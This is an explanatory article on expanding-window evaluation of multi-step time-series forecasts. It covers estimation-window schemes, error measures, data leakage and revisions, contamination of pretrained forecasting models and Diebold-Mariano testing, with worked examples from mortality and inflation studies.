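# Expanding-window evaluation of multi-step forecasts: refitting, holdout length and the choice of error measure

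## How an expanding-window forecast record is built

Expanding-window evaluation measures how accurately a method forecasts a time series, which is a sequence of values in time order, such as monthly unemployment or yearly deaths. The evaluator sets aside the later part of a series of past values, fits the method to the early part and forecasts the next few values. The evaluator then adds one more observation to the data, refits the method and forecasts again, repeating this until the data run out. The method's record is its average error for forecasts one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with each average calculated separately. Economists use such records to choose between models of inflation, demographers between models of mortality, and shops between ways of predicting next week's sales.

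When models are fitted once and judged on one batch of forecasts, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one, according to *Rolling Origin*, Svetunkov's (2025) guide to his forecasting software. With only one series, a single batch also yields one forecast at each distance into the future. Repeating the fit and forecasts from many starting points takes more work but gives several forecasts at each distance, spread over different stretches of history.

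Practitioners disagree on how often to refit the method, how much data to set aside, how far ahead to forecast, and whether to average absolute or squared errors. These choices can change which method performs best, even on the same data.

### Origins, horizons and windows

The series has T observations, $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$. The evaluator uses the first R observations for the first fit and scores the forecasts on the remaining P = T − R observations, called the holdout. The notation follows *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, Clark and McCracken's (2011) survey of the econometric literature.

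The forecast origin, t, is the last date whose data a forecast may use. The horizon, h, is the number of steps from the origin to the target, the value being forecast. A forecast from origin 7 at horizon 3 therefore has observation 10 as its target and is written $\hat{y}_{10|7}$.

At each origin the evaluator fits the model to some set of past observations, the estimation window. Clark and McCracken distinguish three schemes for choosing it. Under the expanding scheme, which econometricians call recursive, the window always starts at the first observation and gains one more at each origin. Under the rolling scheme the window keeps a constant length, so each new observation pushes out the oldest. Under the fixed scheme the evaluator estimates the parameters once, on the first R observations, and never again. For a series of ten observations with R = 6, the windows look like this:

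| Origin | Expanding | Rolling | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 1–7 | 2–7 | 1–6 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 3–8 | 1–6 |
| 9 | 1–9 | 4–9 | 1–6 |

Refitting means estimating a model's parameters again when new data arrive. It does not include changing the form of the model, say by adding a variable. Under the fixed scheme, new data are fed into the model without refitting, so the forecasts still respond to the latest observations. In a 2000 review of out-of-sample tests, Tashman called this use of new data "updating", and used "recalibration" for what most people now call refitting.

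Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that forecasters normally refit classical statistical models at every origin, whereas machine-learning practitioners more often pass in the new data and retrain only occasionally. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares six models on Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses an expanding window throughout, but refits the tree-based models every month and the recurrent neural networks every three months, because training the networks takes a lot of computation. The term "expanding window" therefore doesn't specify how often a model is refitted.

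When h is larger than one, an evaluator can mistakenly train a model on outcomes from after the forecast origin. Suppose a model predicts y three months ahead from today's value of a predictor x. At origin t, the newest pair available for training joins x at t − 3 to y at t, because later outcomes haven't happened yet. An expanding window of t observations therefore supplies only t − h training pairs, which is why the sum in Clark and McCracken's estimation formula stops at t − h. If the sum runs to t, it includes outcomes from after the origin, and the record will overstate the model's accuracy.

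### Words with two meanings

"Rolling origin," the most common name for the procedure, is easy to misread because it refers only to the movement of the origin. The window behind the origin may grow or keep its length, and Hewamalage and colleagues use the name for both versions, as does *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025). In R, the function described in rsample's *Rolling Origin Forecast Resampling* produces an expanding window by default, whereas the 36 "rolling-origin rounds" in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) all use a window of 36 observations.

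Usage is sometimes inconsistent. *Grouped multivariate and functional time series forecasting* (2017) uses both "expanding window" and "rolling-window approach" in the same passage for one procedure, in which the sample grows from 25 years of Japanese mortality data to 26 and onwards. The quickest check is whether the first observation ever drops out. If it stays in at every origin and the window keeps growing, the window is expanding, whatever the paper calls it.

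"Fixed" is similarly ambiguous. In econometrics, a fixed scheme estimates the parameters once. *Fixed window approach*, a tutorial for an R package, uses the word for a window of fixed length that moves forward and drops old observations, which is the rolling scheme.

"Recursive" has two unrelated meanings in forecasting. Econometricians use it for the expanding window, and Shang and Jiménez-Varón (2026), in *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series*, use it in roughly this way when they call their expanding-window design a recursive procedure. It also names a technique for forecasting more than one step ahead. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) describes this technique as training a single model to predict the next value, then treating that prediction as data and applying the model again to predict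 the value after it. The technique is also called "iterated" or "multi-stage". Its usual rival is the direct strategy, which *Stratify* (2024) defines as a separate model for each horizon, each using only observed data. Both strategies can be used with either an expanding or a rolling window, so calling the window "expanding" rather than "recursive" avoids confusion.

### The procedure

With the terms in place, building the record takes six steps.

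1. Choose R, the size of the first estimation window, and H, the longest horizon of interest. Set the origin t to R.
2. Fit the method to observations 1 to t. Any scaling, smoothing or choice of settings must use these observations and no others.
3. Forecast observations t + 1, t + 2 and so on up to t + H, or up to T if the data end sooner.
4. Move the origin forward by one, so that the window takes in one more observation, and repeat steps 2 and 3. The last origin is T − 1.
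5. Subtract every forecast from the value that occurred. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.
6. Group the errors by horizon and average within each group.

Step 2 is prone to mistakes because each holdout observation is first a target and then, at later origins, part of the estimation window. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this makes data leakage easy. For example, smoothing or normalising the whole series before splitting it puts information about the future into the first fit.

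For step 6, forecasters mostly use one of two averages. The mean absolute forecast error at horizon h is

$$\mathrm{MAFE}(h)=\frac{1}{P-h+1}\sum_{t=R}^{T-h}\left|\,y_{t+h}-\hat{y}_{t+h|t}\,\right|$$

and the mean squared forecast error is

$$\mathrm{MSFE}(h)=\frac{1}{P-h+1}\sum_{t=R}^{T-h}\left(y_{t+h}-\hat{y}_{t+h|t}\right)^2.$$

RMSFE, the square root of MSFE, has the same units as the data and always ranks two methods the same way MSFE does. Many authors leave out the F and write MAE, MSE and RMSE.

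The divisor P − h + 1 is the number of forecasts at horizon h, and it falls by one with each additional step ahead. The earliest usable origin is R and the latest is T − h, because a forecast from any later origin would have a target beyond the end of the data. That gives T − h − R + 1 origins, which equals P − h + 1 because T − R = P.

The averages at different horizons therefore cover different stretches of the holdout. Observation R + 1 is a target only at horizon 1, while the final observation is a target at every horizon. Svetunkov shows how to keep the number of forecasts the same at each horizon, using a series of 25 observations, eight origins and forecasts up to three steps ahead. If the origins run from 17 to 24, there are eight one-step forecasts, seven two-step forecasts and six three-step forecasts. If they run from 15 to 22, there are eight of each, but the first window is two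 observations shorter and the one-step forecasts never reach the last two observations. He suggests letting the number of forecasts shrink with the horizon when the sample is small.

P − h + 1 is the maximum number of forecasts, and real studies often have fewer. The Canadian study's 68-month holdout, from September 2020 to April 2026, yields 57 evaluation points at horizons of one, three and six months and 45 at twelve months. These counts allow for the data that longer-horizon targets need, and the scores cover only dates common to all six models. Moving the origin several steps at a time to save computing also produces fewer forecasts than the formula allows.

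### Twenty years of deaths

Mortality forecasting is a clear example. Its horizons are unusually long because insurers and pension funds care about deaths decades away. The data are life-table death counts, which give, for each year, the number of people out of a notional 100,000 births who would die at each age under that year's death rates.

*Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (2025) uses an expanding window on Australian data from 1921 to 2020. The first fit uses the 80 years up to 2000 and leaves 20 for evaluation, so R = 80, P = 20 and T = 100.

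| Origin | Years in the window | Target years | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 80 | 2001–2020 | 20 |
| 2001 | 81 | 2002–2020 | 19 |
| 2002 | 82 | 2003–2020 | 18 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 2019 | 99 | 2020 | 1 |

The table lists the number of forecasts from each origin. Counting by horizon gives the same numbers: 20 one-step forecasts, 19 two-step forecasts, and so on down to one twenty-step forecast, for a total of 210. Twenty of these have 2020 as their target and only one has 2001. The score at horizon 20 is based on a single forecast, from origin 2000 for 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

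Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries*, apply the same 20-year holdout to 24 countries, treating men and women separately. The tests are not equivalent even though P is the same, because the national series differ in length and end in different years. Sweden's data begin in 1751 and leave an R of 253 years for the first fit, while Slovakia's leave 50. Slovakia's holdout ends in 2019, just before the pandemic, and Denmark's runs to 2024.

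A mortality forecast is a curve with one value for each of 111 ages, so Shang and Haberman divide by 111 × (21 − h), where 21 − h is again P − h + 1. They score the curves with two measures of the distance between probability distributions instead of MAFE or MSFE, but this choice does not affect the count. Shang's earlier *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations* (2016) used MAFE and RMSFE on a 30-year holdout of British death rates and divided by 31 − h times the number of ages.

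### A ten-observation example

A much smaller series makes it possible to check every number by hand:

10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 18

The series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 18 rises by 2 at each step through the ninth observation and then drops by 8. With an initial estimation window of R = 6 observations and a holdout of P = 4, the holdout values are 22, 24, 26 and 18, and the forecast origins are 6, 7, 8 and 9. The longest horizon is 3.

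Two simple methods compete. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value at every horizon. It has no parameters, so there is nothing to refit. It is also a serious benchmark: Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no method can truly beat it on a random walk, a series in which each change is pure chance. The drift forecast adds to the last value h times the average past change,

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t}=y_t+h\,\frac{y_t-y_1}{t-1},$$

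which amounts to drawing a straight line from the first observation to the latest one and extending it. Its one parameter is the slope, and the evaluator refits it at each origin. At origin 6 the slope is (20 − 10)/5 = 2. At origins 7, 8 and 9 it is 12/6, 14/7 and 16/8, so it is 2 every time, and refitting makes no difference in this example, though it can in others. The slope would first change at origin 10, to 8/9, by which time there is nothing left to forecast.

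Here is every forecast and every error:

| Origin | Horizon | Observed value | Naive forecast | Naive error | Drift forecast | Drift error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 22 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 26 | 20 | 6 | 26 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 26 | 22 | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 18 | 22 | −4 | 28 | −10 |
| 8 | 1 | 26 | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
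| 8 | 2 | 18 | 24 | −6 | 28 | −10 |
| 9 | 1 | 18 | 26 | −8 | 28 | −10 |

The number of forecasts at horizon h is P − h + 1, which gives four at horizon 1, three at horizon 2 and two at horizon 3. The absolute errors of the naive forecasts are 2, 2, 2 and 8 at horizon 1; 4, 4 and 6 at horizon 2; and 6 and 4 at horizon 3. The absolute errors of the drift forecasts are 0 except on the last target at each horizon, where they are 10.

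At one step, the naive method's MAFE is (2 + 2 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3.5 and its MSFE is (4 + 4 + 4 + 64)/4 = 19. For drift the same sums are 10/4 = 2.5 and 100/4 = 25. Doing this at all three horizons fills the grid:

| | MAFE, h = 1 | MAFE, h = 2 | MAFE, h = 3 | MSFE, h = 1 | MSFE, h = 2 | MSFE, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.5 | 4.67 | 5 | 19 | 22.7 | 26 |
| Drift | 2.5 | 3.33 | 5 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 |
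| Better | Drift | Drift | Tie | Naive | Naive | Naive |

The better method depends on the error measure. Drift has the smaller absolute error at one and two steps and ties at three. The naive forecast has the smaller squared error throughout, since squaring gives a single large miss more weight. The same nine pairs of forecasts would therefore lead someone to recommend drift if they reported only one-step MAFE, but the naive method if they reported only MSFE.

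Published tables can be just as uneven. Shang and Jiménez-Varón held out ten years of Japanese death rates by prefecture. Their comparisons included two versions of a model, with and without a term for how the gap between the sexes varies by prefecture. For women, the version with the term has a lower or equal RMSFE at every horizon up to seven years (0.0025 against 0.0028 at one year, for example). From eight years on, the version without it has the lower RMSFE, with 0.0043 against 0.0050 at ten years, where the only target year is 2023.

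## The first view: a record should repeat the forecaster's real situation

The surest test of a forecasting method is to publish its forecasts today and wait for the outcomes. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) treats this as the ideal but accepts that evaluators often can't wait that long. The usual substitute is to run the method on past data. On the first view, such a test can be trusted only if, at every origin, the method uses nothing beyond what a forecaster would have had on that date.

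The rule covers more than the data. A forecast from origin t has the form

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t}=g_t(\mathcal{I}_t,\hat{\theta}_t),$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the information available on date t, $\hat{\theta}_t$ stands for the model's parameters, and $g_t$ is the form of the model, including every setting that the forecaster chooses. All three must come from information available by date t. Anything later that gets in is a leak.

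The argument for the rule is that people use a record to judge how large a method's errors will be once they rely on it. Those future forecasts will have no information about what happens next. If the past forecasts had some, their task was easier and their average error will be too low. Such a leak also helps some methods more than others. The naive forecast can't benefit because it only repeats the last value, while a flexible model with many parameters can benefit a great deal. A leak can therefore put the wrong method first, which is worse than making every method look slightly too good.

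On this basis, Tashman recommended using many origins for individual series, refitting at each one and testing on more than one period. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, describe the usual practice of reserving the end of each series for testing. This keeps the data in time order, but they object that it leaves part of the data unused. The refitting schedule should also match the forecaster's real one. If a firm will retrain its model only once a quarter, the evaluation should refit once a quarter too. A firm might choose that schedule because *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* found that less frequent retraining often made forecasts steadier.

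### Why a good fit to the past misleads

Some forecasters skip the replay and choose whichever model fits the whole series best. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) calls this a common "worst practice" and quotes the statistician Rob Hyndman: "A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well."

Fitting adjusts the parameters to the noise in the data as well as to the pattern. Suppose a regression has the right form, with k coefficients and n observations, and the noise has variance σ². Its average squared error will be about σ²(1 − k/n) on the data used for fitting and about σ²(1 + k/n) on new outcomes at the same predictor values. Adding coefficients therefore lowers the error on the fitting data and raises the error on new outcomes.

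Armstrong gives an extreme example, in which a fictional analyst named Tom Swift studies sales of "caribou chips" in 31 countries, using data taken entirely from a table of random digits. Tom starts with 30 possible predictors, lets a stepwise procedure pick eight of them and drops three outliers. The regression reaches an adjusted R-squared of 0.85. With nine coefficients (eight predictors and a constant) and 28 countries, the formulas above give an error of about 68% of the noise variance on the fitted data and 132% on new data. Adjusted R-squared corrects for that gap, but not for searching through 30 candidates or removing outliers.

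Time series are at least as vulnerable, because series that trend over the same years tend to correlate even when they are unrelated. Armstrong cites a 1961 experiment by Ames and Reiter, who took 25-year series at random from a volume of historical US statistics and regressed each on two to six other randomly chosen series. They could usually "explain" more than half of the variance.

Some evidence suggests that choosing by past forecasts works better. The paper *Sliding simulation* proposed a procedure that chooses among methods by their out-of-sample accuracy, separately for each horizon. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a large forecasting contest whose results appeared in 1982, the procedure beat the contest's best method by a large margin. The procedure changed the selection rule and also allowed a different method at each horizon, so we can't tell from this result how much the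 selection rule contributed.

### One origin or many

A single split can satisfy the information rule perfectly and still be a weak test. The ten-observation series shows how much depends on where the split falls. Suppose the evaluator had used only one of its four origins and averaged the absolute errors over whatever horizons that origin could reach:

| Only origin used | Naive | Drift | Better |
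|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | Drift |
| 7 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Tie |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | Naive |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | Naive |

Both splits are allowed, but an evaluator who split after observation 6 would report that the drift forecast has no error, while one who split after observation 8 would recommend the naive forecast.

Testing from many origins also matches the way people use forecasts. A central bank or a shop forecasts every month or every week, from good starting points and bad ones, and needs to know how the method does over the whole run. Bergmeir (2013), in *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting*, a thesis that reprints the article with Benítez, says a test set should have adequacy, meaning enough errors for a steady average, and diversity, meaning errors from different conditions. A single origin provides neither unless the evaluator has many series.

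### What to keep out of each forecast

An evaluation that repeats the forecaster's real situation must exclude later values of the target series and, less obviously, later values of predictors that the forecaster could not have known. Bergmeir plots daily electricity consumption in France against the temperature in Paris. People use more power in colder weather, and the cold wave of February 2012 shows up in both series. A forecaster in January 2012 could have used a weather forecast. If the evaluation instead gives the model the recorded February temperatures, it includes information about the cold wave that no forecaster had, and the errors will be smaller than anyone could have achieved. Calendar variables can be included because a forecaster in January already knows which days in February are Sundays.

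Scaling can also leak later data into a forecast, in a way that is harder to notice. Many models work better when the evaluator first scales the data to a fixed range, say 0 to 1. In the ten-observation series, the lowest value is 10 and the highest is 26. If the evaluator scales with the range of the full series, observation 6, which is 20, becomes (20 − 10)/(26 − 10) = 0.625, which implies to the model at origin 6 that the series has room to rise. With the range known at origin 6, the same observation becomes 1, the top of the scale. The code for the two versions looks almost identical, but a forecaster at origin 6 could have used only the second.

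The settings that a forecaster fixes before fitting, such as the size of a neural network, count as part of the model. An evaluator who tries twenty settings and reports the one with the lowest holdout error has used the holdout to build the model. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026), a study of the S&P 500 share index, avoided this by setting aside the last tenth of the training period for tuning. It also computed the scaling constants from the training data only.

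Sitaula and Opitz document how far faulty design can inflate accuracy. They predicted the next day's closing level, using data from 2006 to 2025 and a test period of 966 trading days. They compared linear regressions with two kinds of recurrent neural network, training each network configuration 30 times from different random starting points. They then identified three practices in the published literature that make such models look better than they are.

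One practice is to smooth the prices before testing, so that the score measures the distance to a smoothed series instead of to the actual closing prices. Smoothing removes much of the unpredictable daily movement, and Sitaula and Opitz estimate that it lowers RMSE by 10 to 20 index points. Another practice is to train the same network many times and report the best run, which they estimate lowers RMSE by 1 to 3 points. A forecaster can't do this, because the best run is known only after the outcomes are in. Among their 180 runs of single-layer recurrent networks, the lowest RMSE was 52.99, although no configuration averaged below 56.

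The remaining habit is to leave out the naive forecast. Its RMSE on the test period was 53.16, while the best model families averaged around 54. The naive forecast's correlation with the actual closing levels was 0.997, so a correlation above 0.99 is not evidence of skill on this task, even though it looks impressive in an abstract.

Sitaula and Opitz estimate that together these habits can turn a properly measured RMSE of about 55 into a reported 34. Their ranges for the two separate effects add up to between 11 and 23 points, so this 21-point drop requires smoothing to have nearly the largest effect they think it can. Even an 11-point drop would make a model that loses to the naive forecast seem to beat it comfortably.

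Rival methods need the same treatment. Armstrong describes a study that fitted its own model to 28 observations and the competing model to two, and used recent data for its own model and older data for the competitor. No future data leaked into the comparison, but no real forecaster would have handicapped the alternative that way.

### Figures that changed after the forecast

Statistical agencies revise their figures. The first estimate of US economic growth for the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4%, the second was −1.5% and the third was −1.6%. Someone who downloads the series today gets the latest version of every figure, including for dates when forecasters had only the first. Most replays use such data, including the Canadian study of unemployment and inflation described earlier. Their forecasts therefore use information from the future even when the windows are in the correct order.

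To measure how much this matters, Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, used a Federal Reserve archive that stores every published version of a series with its release date. For any date τ they could look up

$$y_t^{\mathrm{asof}(\tau)}=\text{the version of } y_t \text{ in force on date } \tau .$$

Agyekum and Obese built two copies of a US dataset running from 2000 to 2026. For each month, the real-time copy held the predictor values known on the day the agency first published that month's inflation figure, and the other copy held today's revised values. Eight models, refitted each month on an expanding window, forecast inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, giving 208, 206 and 204 forecasts at those horizons. Agyekum and Obese scored both copies against the final revised inflation rate, so any difference in error had to come from the inputs.

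Revisions varied a lot between series. The agencies revised each payroll figure about 13 times on average and each unemployment figure about twice. They revised consumer-price inflation about five times, but those changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points.

At 12 months the RMSFEs of five of the eight models were as follows:

| Model | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
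| Naive forecast | 2.141 | 2.144 |
| Phillips curve (current inflation and unemployment) | 1.936 | 1.938 |
| Linear regression on nine predictors | 2.170 | 1.776 |
| Elastic Net (a regression that shrinks its coefficients) | 1.996 | 1.771 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 1.304 | 1.451 |

The simple models perform about the same on revised and real-time data. The nine-predictor regression, however, easily beats the Phillips curve on revised data but loses even to the naive forecast on real-time data. Elastic Net also beats the Phillips curve only on revised data. Gradient boosting wins on both and does slightly better on real-time data, so its lead doesn't come from using revised data.

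Apart from one result that Agyekum and Obese attribute to a numerical fault, no gap between the two copies is statistically significant. The real-time penalty may also be too large for the models that use economic output. The biggest revision to annual growth was 15.1 percentage points, which Agyekum and Obese link to a 2023 overhaul of the national accounts. A change that large probably comes more from mixing figures from before and after the overhaul than from anything a forecaster faced.

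Their replay also stops short of the strictest version of the rule. They refitted the parameters every month but kept the models' settings fixed, whereas the econometricians Clements and Hendry, whose protocol they follow, ask for the model itself to be derived again at each origin. Still, it seems fairly clear that using revised data is a tolerable shortcut when a model uses only series that revisions barely change, but risky when it relies on payrolls or output.

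### Models that arrive already trained

Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, can be used without refitting at each origin, but their training data may include the holdout. A developer trains one large network on a huge collection of series, and users then apply it to new series without estimating anything, giving it the latest data at each origin. If the developer released the model in 2025, the training collection may include the whole of a holdout running from 2015 to 2024. Moving the origin forward through those years does not prevent this, because the model uses the same parameters at every origin.

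Evaluators also cannot easily check whether a model's training data included the test data, because developers often describe their training data only in outline. A 2025 audit by Meyer and colleagues found that all but a small minority of the datasets in circulation had appeared in at least one model's training data.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, avoided the difficulty by testing only on data that did not yet exist when the developers released their models. They fixed one origin, 1 January 2026, and compared 13 forecasters: four classical methods, three models trained on each dataset and six pretrained models. The seven groups of test data covered Wikipedia page views (daily, weekly and monthly), weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates.

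Pretrained models won five of the seven groups. On electricity, a classical method called Theta ranked first, though not clearly ahead of the best pretrained models. On exchange rates, the test could not distinguish between any of the 13 methods, including a forecast that repeats past values. The largest win was on weekly Wikipedia views, where the best pretrained model's scaled error was 28% below that of the best classical method.

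That win may partly reflect the models' training data. TimesFM is one of the pretrained families, and its developers say that Wikipedia page views made up most of its training collection, about 100 billion data points running to late 2023. The collection could not have included January 2026, but it included an enormous amount of very similar data. To measure the effect, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against one another on every series, so that the difficulty of a series affected all of them alike. On average, TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of a rival family, Chronos, on the 1,500 Wikipedia series and 0.09 places ahead on the other 754.

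The effect is real but modest. Its rank-biserial correlation, which runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation, is 0.13 in size. For a randomly chosen Wikipedia series and a randomly chosen other series, TimesFM's lead over Chronos would be larger on the Wikipedia series about 56 times in 100. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call this an association, not a demonstrated mechanism, since TimesFM might handle spiky web traffic well for some other reason. On the other hand, comparing two model families can only measure the difference in their familiarity with the data. If Chronos had also trained on similar traffic, any shared advantage would cancel out.

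Whether familiarity is a fault depends on what the user wants to forecast. The score is a fair guide to the accuracy that someone forecasting Wikipedia traffic will get, because they benefit from the familiarity too, but someone forecasting hospital admissions should not expect the same gain.

This design also left so little data after the models' release dates that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a single origin, and could forecast only eight months ahead on the monthly series instead of the 18 they intended. With pretrained models, then, it is hard to get both clean data and many origins, at least until enough time has passed since their release.

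### Still only one history

A replay can follow every part of the rule and still mislead, because the past happened only once. Bergmeir treats the data as one possible outcome of a random process, so the measured error is one draw from the range of errors that might have occurred. Extra origins help less than one might expect, because forecasts from different origins can miss the same event. In the ten-observation example, all three of drift's misses come from the fall at observation 10, forecast from three different origins. Agyekum and Obese had more than 200 origins, but for the four models they plotted, three-month-ahead errors jumped from 2021 onwards, when inflation surged after the pandemic, and that episode dominates the average. This record can't show how the models would rank in a surge with a different cause.

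One answer is that the recent past is only one stretch of history, but it is the stretch most like the future. Bergmeir agrees that this may often be true but finds exceptions easy to imagine, and adds that a forecaster who believes it should give recent data more weight when building the model as well as when testing it.

Tashman's better reply is to add series. He recommends precisely described groups, each made up of similar series and clearly different from the others. The evaluator then sees each method under many conditions, and Bergmeir agrees that such a collection could make up for the weakness of a single origin. Armstrong's account of the M-Competition supports this. Two later contests used different series and periods, and their main findings agreed with those of the first.

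The reply works well for a retailer with 30,000 products. It works much less well for a central bank, which forecasts one national inflation rate and can borrow data only from other countries. Those countries went through the same pandemic at the same time, so their histories are not independent of its own.

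## The second view: a record is a sample that needs a statistical test

On the second view, a record is a sample, like the patients in a drug trial. Even a replay that follows the information rule covers a limited number of outcomes, and luck affects all of them. Two equally good methods would almost never have exactly the same average error, so one looks better in nearly every comparison. Before concluding that the method with the lower average error is better, the evaluator has to work out how large a gap luck alone could produce and check that the observed gap is larger.

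### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed the test that most economists now use. It takes two methods' forecasts of the same outcomes and works with the loss differential at each date. For one-step forecasts this is

$$d_{t+1}=L(e_{1,t+1})-L(e_{2,t+1}),$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two forecast errors and L is the loss, such as the square or the absolute value. The null hypothesis, which the evaluator tries to reject, is that the expected value of d is zero.

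The evaluator averages the P differentials to get $\bar d$ and then needs to know how much $\bar d$ would vary by chance. If differentials at different dates are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is the variance of a single differential divided by P. Dividing $\bar d$ by its standard error gives

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_0/P}},\qquad \hat\gamma_0=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=R}^{T-1}(d_{t+1}-\bar d)^2.$$

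When P is large and the null is true, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The loss need not be squared or even symmetric, and the errors may be biased, non-normal and correlated between the two methods. When forecasts are more than one step ahead, their errors overlap, which adds terms to the variance.

In the ten-observation example, the differentials (naive loss minus drift loss) at one step are:

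| Target | Naive error | Drift error | Squared-loss differential | Absolute-loss differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | −8 | −10 | −36 | −2 |

A positive differential means that drift had the smaller loss. For squared loss the average is −6, the variance is (100 + 100 + 100 + 900)/4 = 300, and the standard error is √(300/4) = 8.66, so DM is −0.69. For absolute loss the average is 1, the variance is 3 and the standard error is 0.87, so DM is 1.15.

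Four forecasts are far too few for the normal approximation. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold suggested a correction in 1997, and *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) includes it in its software for forecast tests. For one-step forecasts, the correction multiplies DM by √((P − 1)/P), here 0.87, and compares the result with the t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. The statistics become −0.6 and 1.0, and the 5% cut-off rises from 1.96 to 3.18. Both statistics are well within the cut-off, and they have opposite signs. MAFE and MSFE disagreed earlier about which method is better, but on this view the gap between the methods is too small to distinguish from luck.

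Drift could have lost on no target and still missed significance. If the two methods had tied on observation 10, drift would have been ahead on three targets and behind on none. The uncorrected statistic would then be 3.46, above the critical value of 3.18, but the corrected one would be 3.0.

A small sample can also produce a significant result for the wrong method. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated forecasts of a portfolio's losses on its worst days, such as the worst 1%. With up to two years of daily data, the test sometimes significantly favoured the worse model. Only a tiny fraction of days provides evidence against a model that understates the risk, so that model can look better in a calm sample.

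### Differentials that are correlated over time

The formula above assumes that differentials at different dates are uncorrelated. Estimating parameters can make them correlated, even for one-step forecasts. Under an expanding window, neighbouring origins share nearly all their data, so a parameter that is too high at one origin will probably be too high at the next, and the same method will tend to do worse at both.

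Shin and Schor give an example where this matters. They compared estimates of current-quarter US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The ordinary DM statistic is 2.79, or 2.76 after the small-sample correction, and both are significant at 5%.

They then used four newer tests, which allow for correlation over longer stretches and use larger cut-offs, and none rejected equal accuracy. One gave a statistic of 2.26 against a cut-off of about 2.64. Another cut the 40 quarters into five blocks, averaged the differentials within each block and ran a t-test on the five averages, which gave 2.15 against a cut-off of 2.78. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the newer tests when the two kinds disagree, because the ordinary tests reject too often in short samples.

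The DM test can also miss real differences in accuracy when the loss differentials are strongly correlated. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that naive benchmarks in particular can produce such differentials. The stronger the correlation, the less often the test detects that the benchmark is worse.

### Two meanings of accuracy

An evaluator who tests models, as opposed to finished forecasts, must also decide which kind of accuracy the test is about. Suppose a series consists of a constant μ plus independent noise with variance 1. The small model always forecasts zero. The larger model estimates μ by averaging the t observations so far. Their expected squared errors are 1 + μ² and 1 + 1/t, because the larger model pays for the uncertainty in its average. If μ is 0.1:

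| Observations in the window | Small model | Larger model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.010 | 1.020 | Small |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.010 | Tie |
| 400 | 1.010 | 1.0025 | Larger |

If the larger model's parameter were known exactly, its error would be 1.000, lower than the small model's, so the larger model has better population-level accuracy. When the parameter must be estimated from 50 observations, the small model is more accurate, so it has better finite-sample accuracy. An economist who wants to know whether interest rates help to predict investment needs the population-level comparison, while a firm that must forecast from 50 observations needs the finite-sample one.

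West's 1996 theory and most of Clark and McCracken's tests concern population-level accuracy. Giacomini and White's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006) develops tests of finite-sample accuracy.

### How the expanding window enters West's variance

West used the average loss on the holdout to estimate what the loss would be at the true parameter values. The forecasts come from estimated parameters, which add a second source of chance variation to the average. In Clark and McCracken's notation, the variance of the average loss, multiplied by the number of forecasts, approaches

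$$\Omega=S_{ff}+\lambda_{fh}\,(FBS_{fh}'+S_{fh}B'F')+\lambda_{hh}\,FBS_{hh}B'F'.$$

The first term, $S_{ff}$, is the variance that would remain if the parameters were known. The last term comes from estimating them. F measures how sharply the expected loss changes when the parameters move, and $BS_{hh}B'$ measures how uncertain the estimates are. The middle term accounts for any correlation between these two sources of variance.

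The estimation scheme affects only the two weights, and it does so through π, the ratio P/R. For an expanding window,

$$\lambda_{fh}=1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi},\qquad \lambda_{hh}=2\lambda_{fh}.$$

The weight on the estimation term, $\lambda_{hh}$, compares with the other schemes as follows:

| Scheme | P/R = 0.25 | P/R = 1 | P/R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 0.21 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| Rolling | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
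| Fixed | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

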